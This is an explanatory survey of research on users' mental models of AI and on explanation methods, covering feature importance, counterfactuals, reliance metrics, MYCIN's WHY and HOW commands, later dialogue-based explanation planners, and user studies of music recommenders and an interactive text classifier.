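# Mental models and question-and-answer explanation in AI for high-stakes decisions

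## What a mental model of an AI system is, and how explanations are meant to improve it

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, what it can do and when it fails. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events, and later researchers applied the idea to how people understand machines, from control rooms to computers. Banks, hospitals and public offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that score a loan application or estimate a patient's risk, and a person then decides whether to accept the result. The person's mental model of the system shapes that decision. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds methods for showing why a system produced a given output, partly in the hope of making people's mental models more accurate.

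Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, quote the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's claim that "understanding consists in having a working model of the phenomenon in your mind." In their view, a good explanation of an AI system fits the mental model of the person receiving it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, use the design researcher Donald Norman's account, in which a mental model covers both how a system works and how the person's own actions affect it. Every interaction adjusts the mental model. Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, also include the user's task, goals and situation.

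Knowing how an AI system works is different from knowing what it will do. A loan officer may know that a credit model combines the votes of a hundred decision trees but be unable to predict its decision on the next applicant. A colleague who has never heard of a decision tree may correctly guess most of the model's decisions after watching it for a year. Neither of them necessarily knows the model's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. Knowing that boundary is probably most useful to someone who must accept or reject the model's advice.

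A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can do somebody serious harm, as when a doctor misses a cancer or a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage. Martens and colleagues contrast credit scoring and recruitment with targeted advertising, where people demand much less of an explanation, and the European Union's AI Act likewise grades its rules by risk. One reason to leave a person in charge of high-stakes decisions is responsibility. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, note that humans have a duty of oversight when the stakes are high. The other reason is that a person can correct the system's errors. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), the main promise of a human in the loop is that the human will override the system's wrong recommendations, but in practice people often cannot tell which ones are wrong, so they follow bad advice and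 overrule good advice. Explanations are supposed to help them tell the difference.

### One loan applicant, four explanations

Ines, an invented loan applicant, earns €2,400 a month, pays €600 a month on existing debts and missed one payment in the past year. An AI model predicts the chance that she will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance is above 25%.

Suppose the model works as follows. A typical applicant earns €3,000, repays €400 a month and has missed no payments, and gets a prediction of 12%. Every €100 of income below €3,000 adds one percentage point, and every €100 above it subtracts one, up to an income of €4,000. Every €50 of repayments above €400 adds a point, and every €50 below subtracts one. A missed payment adds five points, or nine if the applicant earns less than €2,500. For Ines that comes to 12 + 6 + 4 + 9 = 31%, and the lender turns her down.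 Nobody could write out a real model in a paragraph like this, so its users depend on partial explanations.

*Feature importance* gives each input a number for how far it pushed this one prediction up or down. A common version uses Shapley values, which divide the gap between a baseline prediction and the actual one among the inputs. Ines's gap is 31 − 12 = 19 points. Her repayments account for 4. Her income alone adds 6 and her missed payment alone adds 5, and the remaining 4 points arise only because the two occur together. The method splits those 4 points evenly, so income gets 8 and the missed payment gets 7. (Software such as SHAP usually takes the average prediction over many applicants as its baseline, while this example uses the prediction for one typical applicant.) The three numbers add up to 19, but a reader can't tell from them that income and missed payments interact.

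A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. If Ines's income had been €2,600, her predicted risk would have been 25% and she would have got the loan. She would also have got it if her repayments had been €300, or if she had not missed the payment. All three counterfactuals are true, so somebody has to choose which ones to tell Ines. Martens and colleagues warn that a lender could cherry-pick, for example by telling a woman about her income but not that the model would have approved her if she had been a man.

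A *curve* plots the prediction as one input varies and the others stay fixed. For Ines, the curve starts at 35% for an income of €2,000 and slopes down to about 30% just below €2,500. At €2,500 it drops by four percentage points, then slopes down to 11% at €4,000 and stays flat after that. The officer can see the sudden drop, which the feature-importance numbers did not show, but cannot see what happens when two inputs change together.

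The officer needs a *what-if query* for that, in which the user picks new inputs and the system returns a new prediction. Raising Ines's income to €2,500 changes her prediction to 26%, and cutting her repayments to €500 changes it to 29%. Either change alone still leads to a refusal. Making both changes gives 24%, and she gets the loan.

The lender could print the feature-importance numbers, a counterfactual or the curve in a letter. Each would then be a static explanation, which arrives once in a fixed form and which Ines cannot ask about. A conversational explanation develops through questions and answers between a user and an explainer, who may be a human or a machine. A what-if query is a very small part of one. Every explanation also has a scope, the set of questions it can validly answer. These four have narrow scopes because they concern only Ines and people close to her in the data.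 Chromik and colleagues call such explanations local, as opposed to global explanations of a model's overall behaviour, and observe that designers often leave users to infer the global behaviour from local explanations. The four explanations also describe only the model, not the world outside it. Martens and colleagues point out that "Why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, and a model can predict well from inputs that do not cause the outcome.

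All this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. A letter attributing the decision to Ines's short time in her job would be unfaithful, because the model doesn't use that information.

### Feeling that one understands

After seeing all four explanations, the loan officer may feel much better informed. Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand a system, while objective understanding is how well they answer questions about it that have right and wrong answers. Hoffman and colleagues offer a scale for perceived understanding, on which users rate statements such as "From the explanation, I know how the [tool] works" from one to five. They caution that a person may report satisfaction while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

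People's feeling that they understand something is a poor guide to how well they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand a mechanism better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next they wrote out, step by step, how four of the items work. They answered a test question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell after people had tried to explain. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts,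 film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One reason people misjudge their understanding of zippers more than recipes may be that they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw photographs of the devices whole, and half saw photographs of them opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and the gap appeared for every device except the spray bottle. Seeing the inside of a stapler only made students notice that it had a mechanism to understand, without reducing what they knew about it.

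There is some dispute about why people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. The usual account is that they discover gaps in their knowledge of that thing. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one phenomenon also lowered their ratings for unrelated ones. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. At least part of the drop therefore seems to be a general loss of confidence, so a lower rating does not show that someone has found the specific gap that matters.

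Chromik and colleagues applied the test to AI in a setting close to Ines's. Participants acted as private lenders on a fictional lending platform and saw 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a model with seven inputs. Shading on each input showed its Shapley value. The researchers watched 40 people use the display, then repeated the study with 107 online workers. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined them on it, so a questionnaire without that examination would have recorded their earlier, higher rating.

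How predictable a system feels can also change without a change in how well people predict it, and vice versa. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) built a six-item questionnaire to measure the feeling and used it with 200 people and a program that judged whether texts were positive or negative. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how often people predicted its output correctly. Adding randomness to the program made their predictions less accurate without making it feel less predictable. People who found the program predictable did tend to predict it better, but those who trusted it more were less accurate.

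The type of explanation also affects how well people feel they understand it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding them less well than people who received feature-based ones did. This result concerns only perceived understanding. Schuff and colleagues cite a classroom study in which students in active lessons learned more than students in ordinary lectures but felt they had learned less, so a harder explanation with lower ratings could still be the better one.

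### Measuring a mental model

Researchers therefore need ways to elicit a mental model without relying on self-ratings. Hoffman and colleagues collected the main methods and described their drawbacks. The table applies five of these methods to the lender's model.

| Method | What the loan officer does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | Guesses the model's verdict on new applicants, with a confidence rating and a reason | Quick | The researcher must justify the choice of cases and analyse the written reasons |
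| Think-aloud | Voices every thought while working through applications | Rich detail | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Teach-back | Explains the model in their own words | The explaining itself teaches | People overestimate how well they understand |
| Diagramming | Draws the inputs and the links between them | Thorough | Slow |
| Glitch detection | Looks for an error that the researcher planted in an explanation | Brings out wrong or oversimplified beliefs | People may argue away whatever does not fit their beliefs |

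A prediction task is easy to score because the researcher just counts the correct guesses. Free descriptions and diagrams take more judgement, and one approach has users compare their own account with an expert's. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, favours combining a prediction task with an interview afterwards. A prediction task alone can miss gaps in a user's understanding, because the score depends on which cases the researcher picked. An officer who has never noticed the jump at €2,500 in the lender's model will do well on a test made up of applicants who earn more than that, but the interview may reveal the gap.

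A user can fail a prediction task because the explanation was unhelpful or because the user misread it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that tests of whether people understand the model do not distinguish between these causes.

### Trust, reliance and two ratios

A good mental model is a means to better decisions, and researchers studying those decisions also have to separate what people report from what they do. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is the act of following advice. The two overlap only partly. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust an adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance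 on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425, explaining about 18% of the variation).

More reliance is not always better, since the advice is sometimes wrong. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance. To measure this, Schemmer and colleagues have each person decide alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The remaining cases give two ratios:

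- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Suppose two loan officers review the same 20 past applications, whose outcomes the lender already knows. Each officer agrees with the AI on ten, of which eight are right and two wrong, and keeps those decisions. They disagree with the AI on the other ten, where the AI is right on six and the officer on four.

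| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| RAIR | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| RSR | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Correct final decisions | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The officers are equally accurate, but Officer A follows the AI's advice too readily and Officer B resists it too much. An explanation that made people more willing to follow advice would therefore help B and harm A. Each officer made more correct decisions than the 12 they would have made alone, but fewer than the AI's 14. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. To do that here, an officer would need at least 15 correct decisions, which requires settling at least seven of the ten disagreements correctly.

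Their own experiment fell short of that standard. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with the help of an AI, and half of them also saw the words that had most influenced its prediction. RAIR was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust was nearly identical in the two groups, at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour.

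Other studies show why a single ratio would mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. A similar tendency may explain a small gain in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. When advice is usually right, following it more often raises people's scores even if they get no better at spotting errors. The ratios are also not a settled standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists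 them as one of three main approaches and finds limited research on whether any of the three work across different fields.

### Must the user be able to ask?

One response to these mixed results is to design better explanations, but Hoffman and colleagues doubt that a fixed explanation can be enough. In their view, being an explanation is a property of an interaction, not of a statement by itself. They list ten questions that might lead a user to seek an explanation, including "What will it do next?", "How do I avoid the failure modes?" and "What would it have done if x were different?" No letter to Ines could answer all ten. Mueller and colleagues likewise describe explanation as exploration, a dialogue in which both sides adapt.

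*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) cautions that interactive explanations give people access to richer information but do not guarantee understanding. People also have to want to ask. According to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may assume they already know how it thinks and skip its explanations. This is the illusion of explanatory depth again, and it is a problem for approaches that rely on dialogue, because the users with the worst mental models may be the ones who ask no questions. It is unclear whether a better explanation is enough or whether users must be able to ask questions, and, if asking does help, what would prompt a confident user to do it.

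## MYCIN: a medical adviser that answered WHY and HOW

Doctors could put questions to an AI system as early as the mid-1970s. Researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN in 1972. Shortliffe's *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* describes the program's task as helping to choose therapy for patients with infections. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge supplied by human specialists. The doctor answered questions about the patient at a terminal, and the program then worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. Whenever it asked for information, the doctor could type WHY instead of an answer. MYCIN did well in formal evaluations but never went into clinical use.

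### Reasoning backwards from a goal

MYCIN's medical judgement consisted of several hundred if-then rules. Rule 9 is one of the simplest. If an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, the rule concludes that it is *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. Certainty factors run from −1, for definitely false, to 1, for definitely true.

The program worked backwards through these rules. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and found the rules whose conclusions were relevant to it. It then checked each rule's conditions, and any condition not yet settled became a new goal. When no rule could supply a fact, such as the result of the staining test, it asked the doctor. Every question came from a rule the program was trying to apply, so showing the doctor that rule would explain the question.

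Edward Shortliffe, who wrote his dissertation on MYCIN, first used this fact for debugging. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, recounts that he added a RULE command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the team realised that the same display in English would be useful to a doctor. Translation was practical because the rules used only 60 building blocks, each with an English template with blanks to fill in. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, added a second command called HOW, and had the program keep a "history tree" of each consultation. The tree stored every goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed.

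### Up with WHY, down with HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. Because "why" could mean several things, MYCIN first prints its interpretation of the doctor's question. It then gives the goal one level up in the tree, which is to find the category of the organism, and displays Rule 37, which connects the question about the infection to that goal. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule will conclude with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

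When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up another level and explains that the category matters because Rule 3 uses it to identify the organism. If the organism shares certain properties with a known member of the category, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.9 that the organism is that member.

HOW goes down the tree instead. MYCIN numbers the statements in its answers, so the doctor can ask how it established statement 1.3, that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. The answer cites Rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, that the organism grows only without oxygen, 0.2. When the doctor asks HOW about statement 1.1, the staining result, MYCIN prints "You said so" and cites question 11, where the doctor entered that result.

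Other routines accepted questions typed in English, either about medicine in general (is blood a sterile site?) or about the current case. A doctor could also ask why the program had *not* reached a conclusion, and it would report what had blocked the rules that could have led to it.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a case where such questions could expose an error. MYCIN asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, and the doctor answers no. MYCIN applies one rule to conclude that the patient is not immunosuppressed, then uses that conclusion in another rule to infer that the patient has not received steroids, both with complete certainty. If the doctor had forgotten a recent course of steroids when answering, asking how MYCIN had ruled them out would lead back to the answer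 that needed correcting.

Finding such an error took some persistence, since each reply usually covered a single rule. Wallis and Shortliffe write in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that the replies were accurate for a portion of the program's reasoning, and that a user who wanted the overall scheme had to call up all the rules involved. Users could type a number after WHY to get a summary of several steps, but they had to decide how many, and they seldom used this option.

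### What physicians said they wanted

The MYCIN team had assumed since the early 1970s that doctors would not accept a program that couldn't explain its advice. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians about this assumption. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The other 61 responded to a questionnaire mailed to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41%. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

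One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of a consultation system. Respondents rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for seven of the demands.

| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show that it understands its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
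| imitate the way physicians think | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first of the 15. The ranking was nearly the same for physicians and a small group of non-physicians. It also stayed the same when registrants filled in the form again after the course, although only half did so. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was impressively accurate.

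The ratings do not quite support that. On the two accuracy items, physicians rated whether a system should *never* make a mistake. No human colleague meets that standard, so physicians who rejected it may still have cared more about accuracy than about explanation. Nobody asked them to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did. All the respondents either came from the area around Stanford or had signed up for a course on the subject, and Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country. The survey also recorded only what physicians wanted, not whether explanations would have helped them understand a system or notice when it was wrong.

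### A rule without its reason

William Clancey, who had helped build MYCIN's explanations, found a gap in them when he tried to use them for teaching. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules as course material for medical students. Clancey was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student, since the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already print them in English.

Clancey's example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. MYCIN could display the rule and report when it had used it, but couldn't explain why the rule held, because nobody had put the reason into the program. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children because it settles in developing bones and discolours the permanent teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls puzzling over the rule in 1975, when he understood all the words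 but couldn't see why it was correct.

A missing reason matters to practising doctors as well as to students. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. A doctor who knows only the age limit can't tell when to make an exception, but one who knows that the harm is stained teeth can weigh it against, say, a life-threatening infection that no other available drug will treat. The justification helps a person find the rule's error boundary, and MYCIN's explanations left it out.

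They also left out why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. Rule 535 mentions alcoholism and Rule 543 mentions steroids, so a student who saw the program ask about alcoholism first might mistake the order for a diagnostic strategy. WHY would not correct the mistake, because it explained only what a question was for. Clancey also found that the certainty factors in many rules mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment, so reading 0.4 as a 40% chance would be wrong.

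Adding the missing reasons was difficult, partly because a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. An explanation of the tetracycline rule starts with teeth, moves to bone, and soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with a reason only slowly and tentatively. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand, and that most people need no further reason to avoid discoloured teeth.

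He tried out the idea in a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection. In that story, an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule links alcoholism to meningitis caused by *Diplococcus*, a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth and throat. The program explained that alcoholics can inhale secretions from the mouth into the lungs and have weak defences, but the reader had to fill in the remaining steps.

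Clancey considered rewriting MYCIN's rules around this causal story and thought it would often be a mistake. Doctors can't observe most of the steps directly, and an experienced doctor goes from the evidence to a diagnosis without working through them. A student needs the causal story to understand this shortcut, but always reasoning through it would make diagnosis slow. The knowledge a program needs to make good decisions is therefore only part of what it needs to explain them. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, similarly found that printing an edited trace of an early expert system's reasoning helped people debug the rules but was of limited value to most users.

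### Answering "Huh?"

The right amount of causal detail depends on the listener. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. Each concept had a complexity score, and by default the program mentioned concepts that scored between the user's rating and two points above it, along with the first and last links of the causal chain. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told that the gland raises calcium in the blood and that the calcium causes stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program raised the upper limit by two points and added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. This method depended on an accurate initial rating, and the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people would often rate themselves too high.

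Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, proposed to rely on the user's reactions instead. They argued that explanation requires a dialogue and that the expert systems of the day could not take part in one. Those systems could not clarify a misunderstood explanation, elaborate on an earlier one, or answer a follow-up question in context. MYCIN did take questions, but *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* concedes that it had "no sense of dialogue", and users had to specify in full what each question was about. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, report from studies of human advisers that people often fail to understand an explanation and frequently ask follow-up questions.

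A system that fills in a template has no record of what each sentence was for, so when the user is puzzled it can only repeat itself. Moore and Paris, in *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, add that if a program records only its overall aim, such as persuading the user to do something, it can only respond to a failure by starting again with a different approach. To repair the sentence that caused the trouble, it needs a record of what that sentence was meant to achieve and how it fitted in with the rest.

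Moore and Swartout therefore built a planner, a program that composes an explanation by breaking a goal into smaller goals until each is small enough to become a sentence. It saved the goals, the strategies it chose for them, and any assumptions it made about the user. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on the wider project, Paris follows the planner through a conversation with a user who wants a LISP program to be easier to maintain. The system recommends replacing the instruction *setq* with *setf*. Both store a value, but *setq* can store it only in a simple named variable, while *setf* can also store it elsewhere, such as in one part of a list.

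The planner's first goal is for the user to want to make the replacement. The strategy it selects has one required part, recommending the change, and two optional parts, persuading the user and making sure the user knows how to do it. It prints only the recommendation. When the user asks "Why?", the planner tries to persuade them, which requires a purpose that the replacement serves and the user shares. It finds six candidates in the system's record of its own reasoning, ranging from applying this replacement to improving the program in general. It picks easier maintenance because the user has asked for that. If it had needed to guess the user's purpose, it would have marked the guess as an assumption.

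The user asks "Why?" a second time. MYCIN's WHY command would have moved up a level and explained why the system was trying to make the program easier to maintain, which this user had requested. Most people would take the question to be about the last thing said, that replacing *setq* with *setf* makes a program easier to maintain. The system uses the planner's record to identify its last statement, so it answers the question the user probably meant. It explains that *setf* works on any "generalized variable". The user asks what that is, gets a definition, and types "Huh?"

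"Huh?" doesn't indicate what went wrong, so the planner uses the record of the last explanation. That explanation was a definition, so the planner picks another strategy for the same goal and gives examples.

Software of the period could handle the vaguest complaints, but longer follow-up questions were harder because they often mixed remarks about the explanation with questions about the subject. Moore and Swartout (1990), in *Pointing*, avoided much of this difficulty by letting users point at the part of the text they wanted clarified. This, too, required the system to have a record of what each part was for.

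These demonstrations showed that a program could respond sensibly to a confused user. They did not measure whether the user understood more afterwards or made better decisions, and researchers did not test conversational explanations of learned models for these effects until decades later. The argument persuaded Clancey, who wrote in 1993 that he had not discussed explanation as a negotiation between two parties because he had viewed the program as an all-knowing expert.

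### Faithful because the rules did the work

MYCIN's answers were incomplete, but they accurately reported what the program had done. MYCIN displayed the same rules it used to reason, so if an expert changed a rule, both the advice and the explanation changed. Moore and Paris call this property fidelity. They require a system to compose explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems, since text written in advance can become false when the program changes. MYCIN did not fully meet this standard. Its programmers had built their own understanding of how the program selected and tried rules into the explanation routines, so a change to that procedure could have made some answers wrong.

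Clancey's remedy also raises a problem of faithfulness. His meningitis program gave sound medical reasons for MYCIN's rules, but MYCIN had not used those reasons to reach its conclusions. A doctor who read them might credit MYCIN with an understanding of infection that it lacked. The project that Paris describes avoided this problem by using software to derive the system's specific actions from general principles and record each step, so the system could justify an action by reporting how it had been derived.

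Neither approach carries over to most of the models that banks and hospitals now use, because nobody writes their rules. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit the data. Some learned models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough to read. A printout of a large neural network's numbers would describe it exactly but be of no use to a doctor. Developers have to add a separate method, such as Shapley values, to summarise or approximate what the model did, or have a language model write an account in plain English. Either kind of explanation can be wrong about the model even when the model works normally, and a user who types WHY and gets a fluent reply can't easily tell.

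## A music recommender: how much of a system to explain

Developers who explain a learned model have to decide how much of it to describe and how far to simplify it. More detail could improve users' mental models, or it could exhaust users. Some early experiments on this question used music recommenders, where a mistake meant only that someone heard a song they disliked.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

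*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested AuPair, an internet radio program that starts from an artist the user names and plays songs by similar artists. Users could steer it by rating songs, by complaining that a song was too mellow, or by telling it to prefer or avoid a style such as garage rock. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on these controls, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how the program worked. Those 30 learned, for example, that it compared the words people use to describe artists and gave more weight to unusual words. A listener who knows this can work out that asking for "Merseybeat" will steer the station better than asking for "oldies", which describes far more artists.

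Participants then used AuPair on their own and returned on the fifth day. After the lesson and again at the end, they answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four possible actions. Participants picked an action and reported how many options they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 (a guess) to 4 (certain). A right answer added that value to their total and a wrong answer subtracted it, so totals could range from −24 to +24.

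The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. Using the program did not teach people how it worked, but it did make those without the lesson more confident that they knew. By the fifth day, their confidence in their account of the program had risen from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost level with the other group's 5.3, although they still understood the program less well.

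It is less clear that better mental models led to better control. Only the listener can judge a playlist, so the researchers asked participants whether adjusting the program had been worth the effort and how satisfied they were with the music. The quality of a participant's mental model at the end predicted neither answer. Participants whose mental models improved more over the five days were more likely to say the effort had been worthwhile, but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers (p = 0.041). The link between improvement and satisfaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

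Kulesza and colleagues take this as a sign that improving a mental model helps people control a system. People may instead have learned by making adjustments, but the researchers doubt this because the number of adjustments correlated with improvement only in the group that had taken the extra lesson. The evidence is weak either way, because they ran several tests on the same data, and a result that only just passes the usual threshold could easily be chance.

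### Sound and complete explanations

A human teacher gave the lessons on AuPair, but few systems come with a teacher. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) instead used printed explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. Soundness, a kind of faithfulness, is the extent to which what an explanation says about the system is true. Completeness is the extent to which it covers the whole system. A letter that told Ines exactly how her income affected her predicted risk, and nothing else, would be sound but incomplete. A letter that covered all three inputs but described every missed payment as worth five points, whatever the applicant's income, would be complete but partly unsound.

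The new recommender worked in two stages. First, the participant named five artists, and the program searched the records of 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar tastes. It then picked 20 more artists those users listened to. Second, 100 decision trees voted on whether the participant would like each song, using features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people each heard up to eight recommended songs, with one of four versions of the explanation. Every version listed the song features the program could use.

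| Version | How it explained the choice of song | What else it showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real decision trees | All 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty, a flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium on both | One tree that approximated the hundred | Ten similar listeners, the program's certainty | Mostly low scores |
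| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real decision trees | Five similar listeners | Some of the worst scores |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature, such as loudness | The same extras as the sound and complete version | Second-best average score, least trust |

The researchers scored each participant's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the recommender from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The fullest explanation worked best, and only the people who saw it correctly described how the recommender picked songs. The researchers had expected it to overload people and the medium one to work best.

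Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People who saw the real decision trees studied them closely, neglected the flow chart if they had one, and expressed more than twice as many doubts and open questions as the others. People who saw the single-feature explanation tended not to trust it, and one could not understand why the program kept going back to loudness. This group correctly thought the explanation was oversimplified, but wrongly thought it was also incomplete. Participants in general did not distinguish the two faults. When they rated the soundness and completeness of their explanations separately on 21-point scales, the scores differed by only 1.5 points on average.

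All 17 participants at some point thought the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had the list of its inputs in front of them. Each version had only four or five participants, so the differences between versions are suggestive at best. Participants also could not steer the recommender, so the study could not test whether a better mental model gives people better control.

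### Correcting a classifier through its explanation

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, ran that test with EluciDebug, a program whose accuracy they could measure. It sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball, and had learned from only ten messages. The 77 participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Thirty-seven of them could only put messages in the right folder for the program to learn from, as with a spam filter. The other 40 could do that too, but they also saw the words the program relied on, drawn as bars. They could correct the program by editing this explanation, either by adding or removing words or by dragging a bar up or down.

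EluciDebug considers how many messages each folder holds and how typical each word in a new message is of each folder. It estimates the probability of word *w* in folder *c* as

P(w | c) = (n + a) / (N + A)

where *n* is how often the word occurs in the folder and *N* is the total for all the words the program uses. The allowance *a*, normally 1, stops a word the program has not yet seen in a folder from getting a probability of zero, and *A* is the sum of the allowances. Dragging a bar changes *a*.

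Suppose the program uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in each folder. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probabilities are 4/50 = 0.08 for hockey and 1/50 = 0.02 for baseball, so each "Stanley" in a message multiplies the odds of hockey by four. A user who drags the hockey bar up until the allowance is 5 raises the hockey probability to 8/54, or about 0.148, and the multiplier to about 7.4. If the folders hold equal numbers of messages and "Stanley" is the only listed word in a new one, the program's confidence that it is about hockey rises from 80% to 88%.

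The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program found. People who could edit the explanation averaged 0.85, against 0.77 for the others, although they labelled an average of only 47 messages and the others labelled 182. When the researchers later retrained the programs on every word in the labelled messages, instead of a short list of words, the people who had only labelled messages did better, with 0.94 against 0.87. Labelling may work better than editing explanations where labelling is quick and examples are plentiful.

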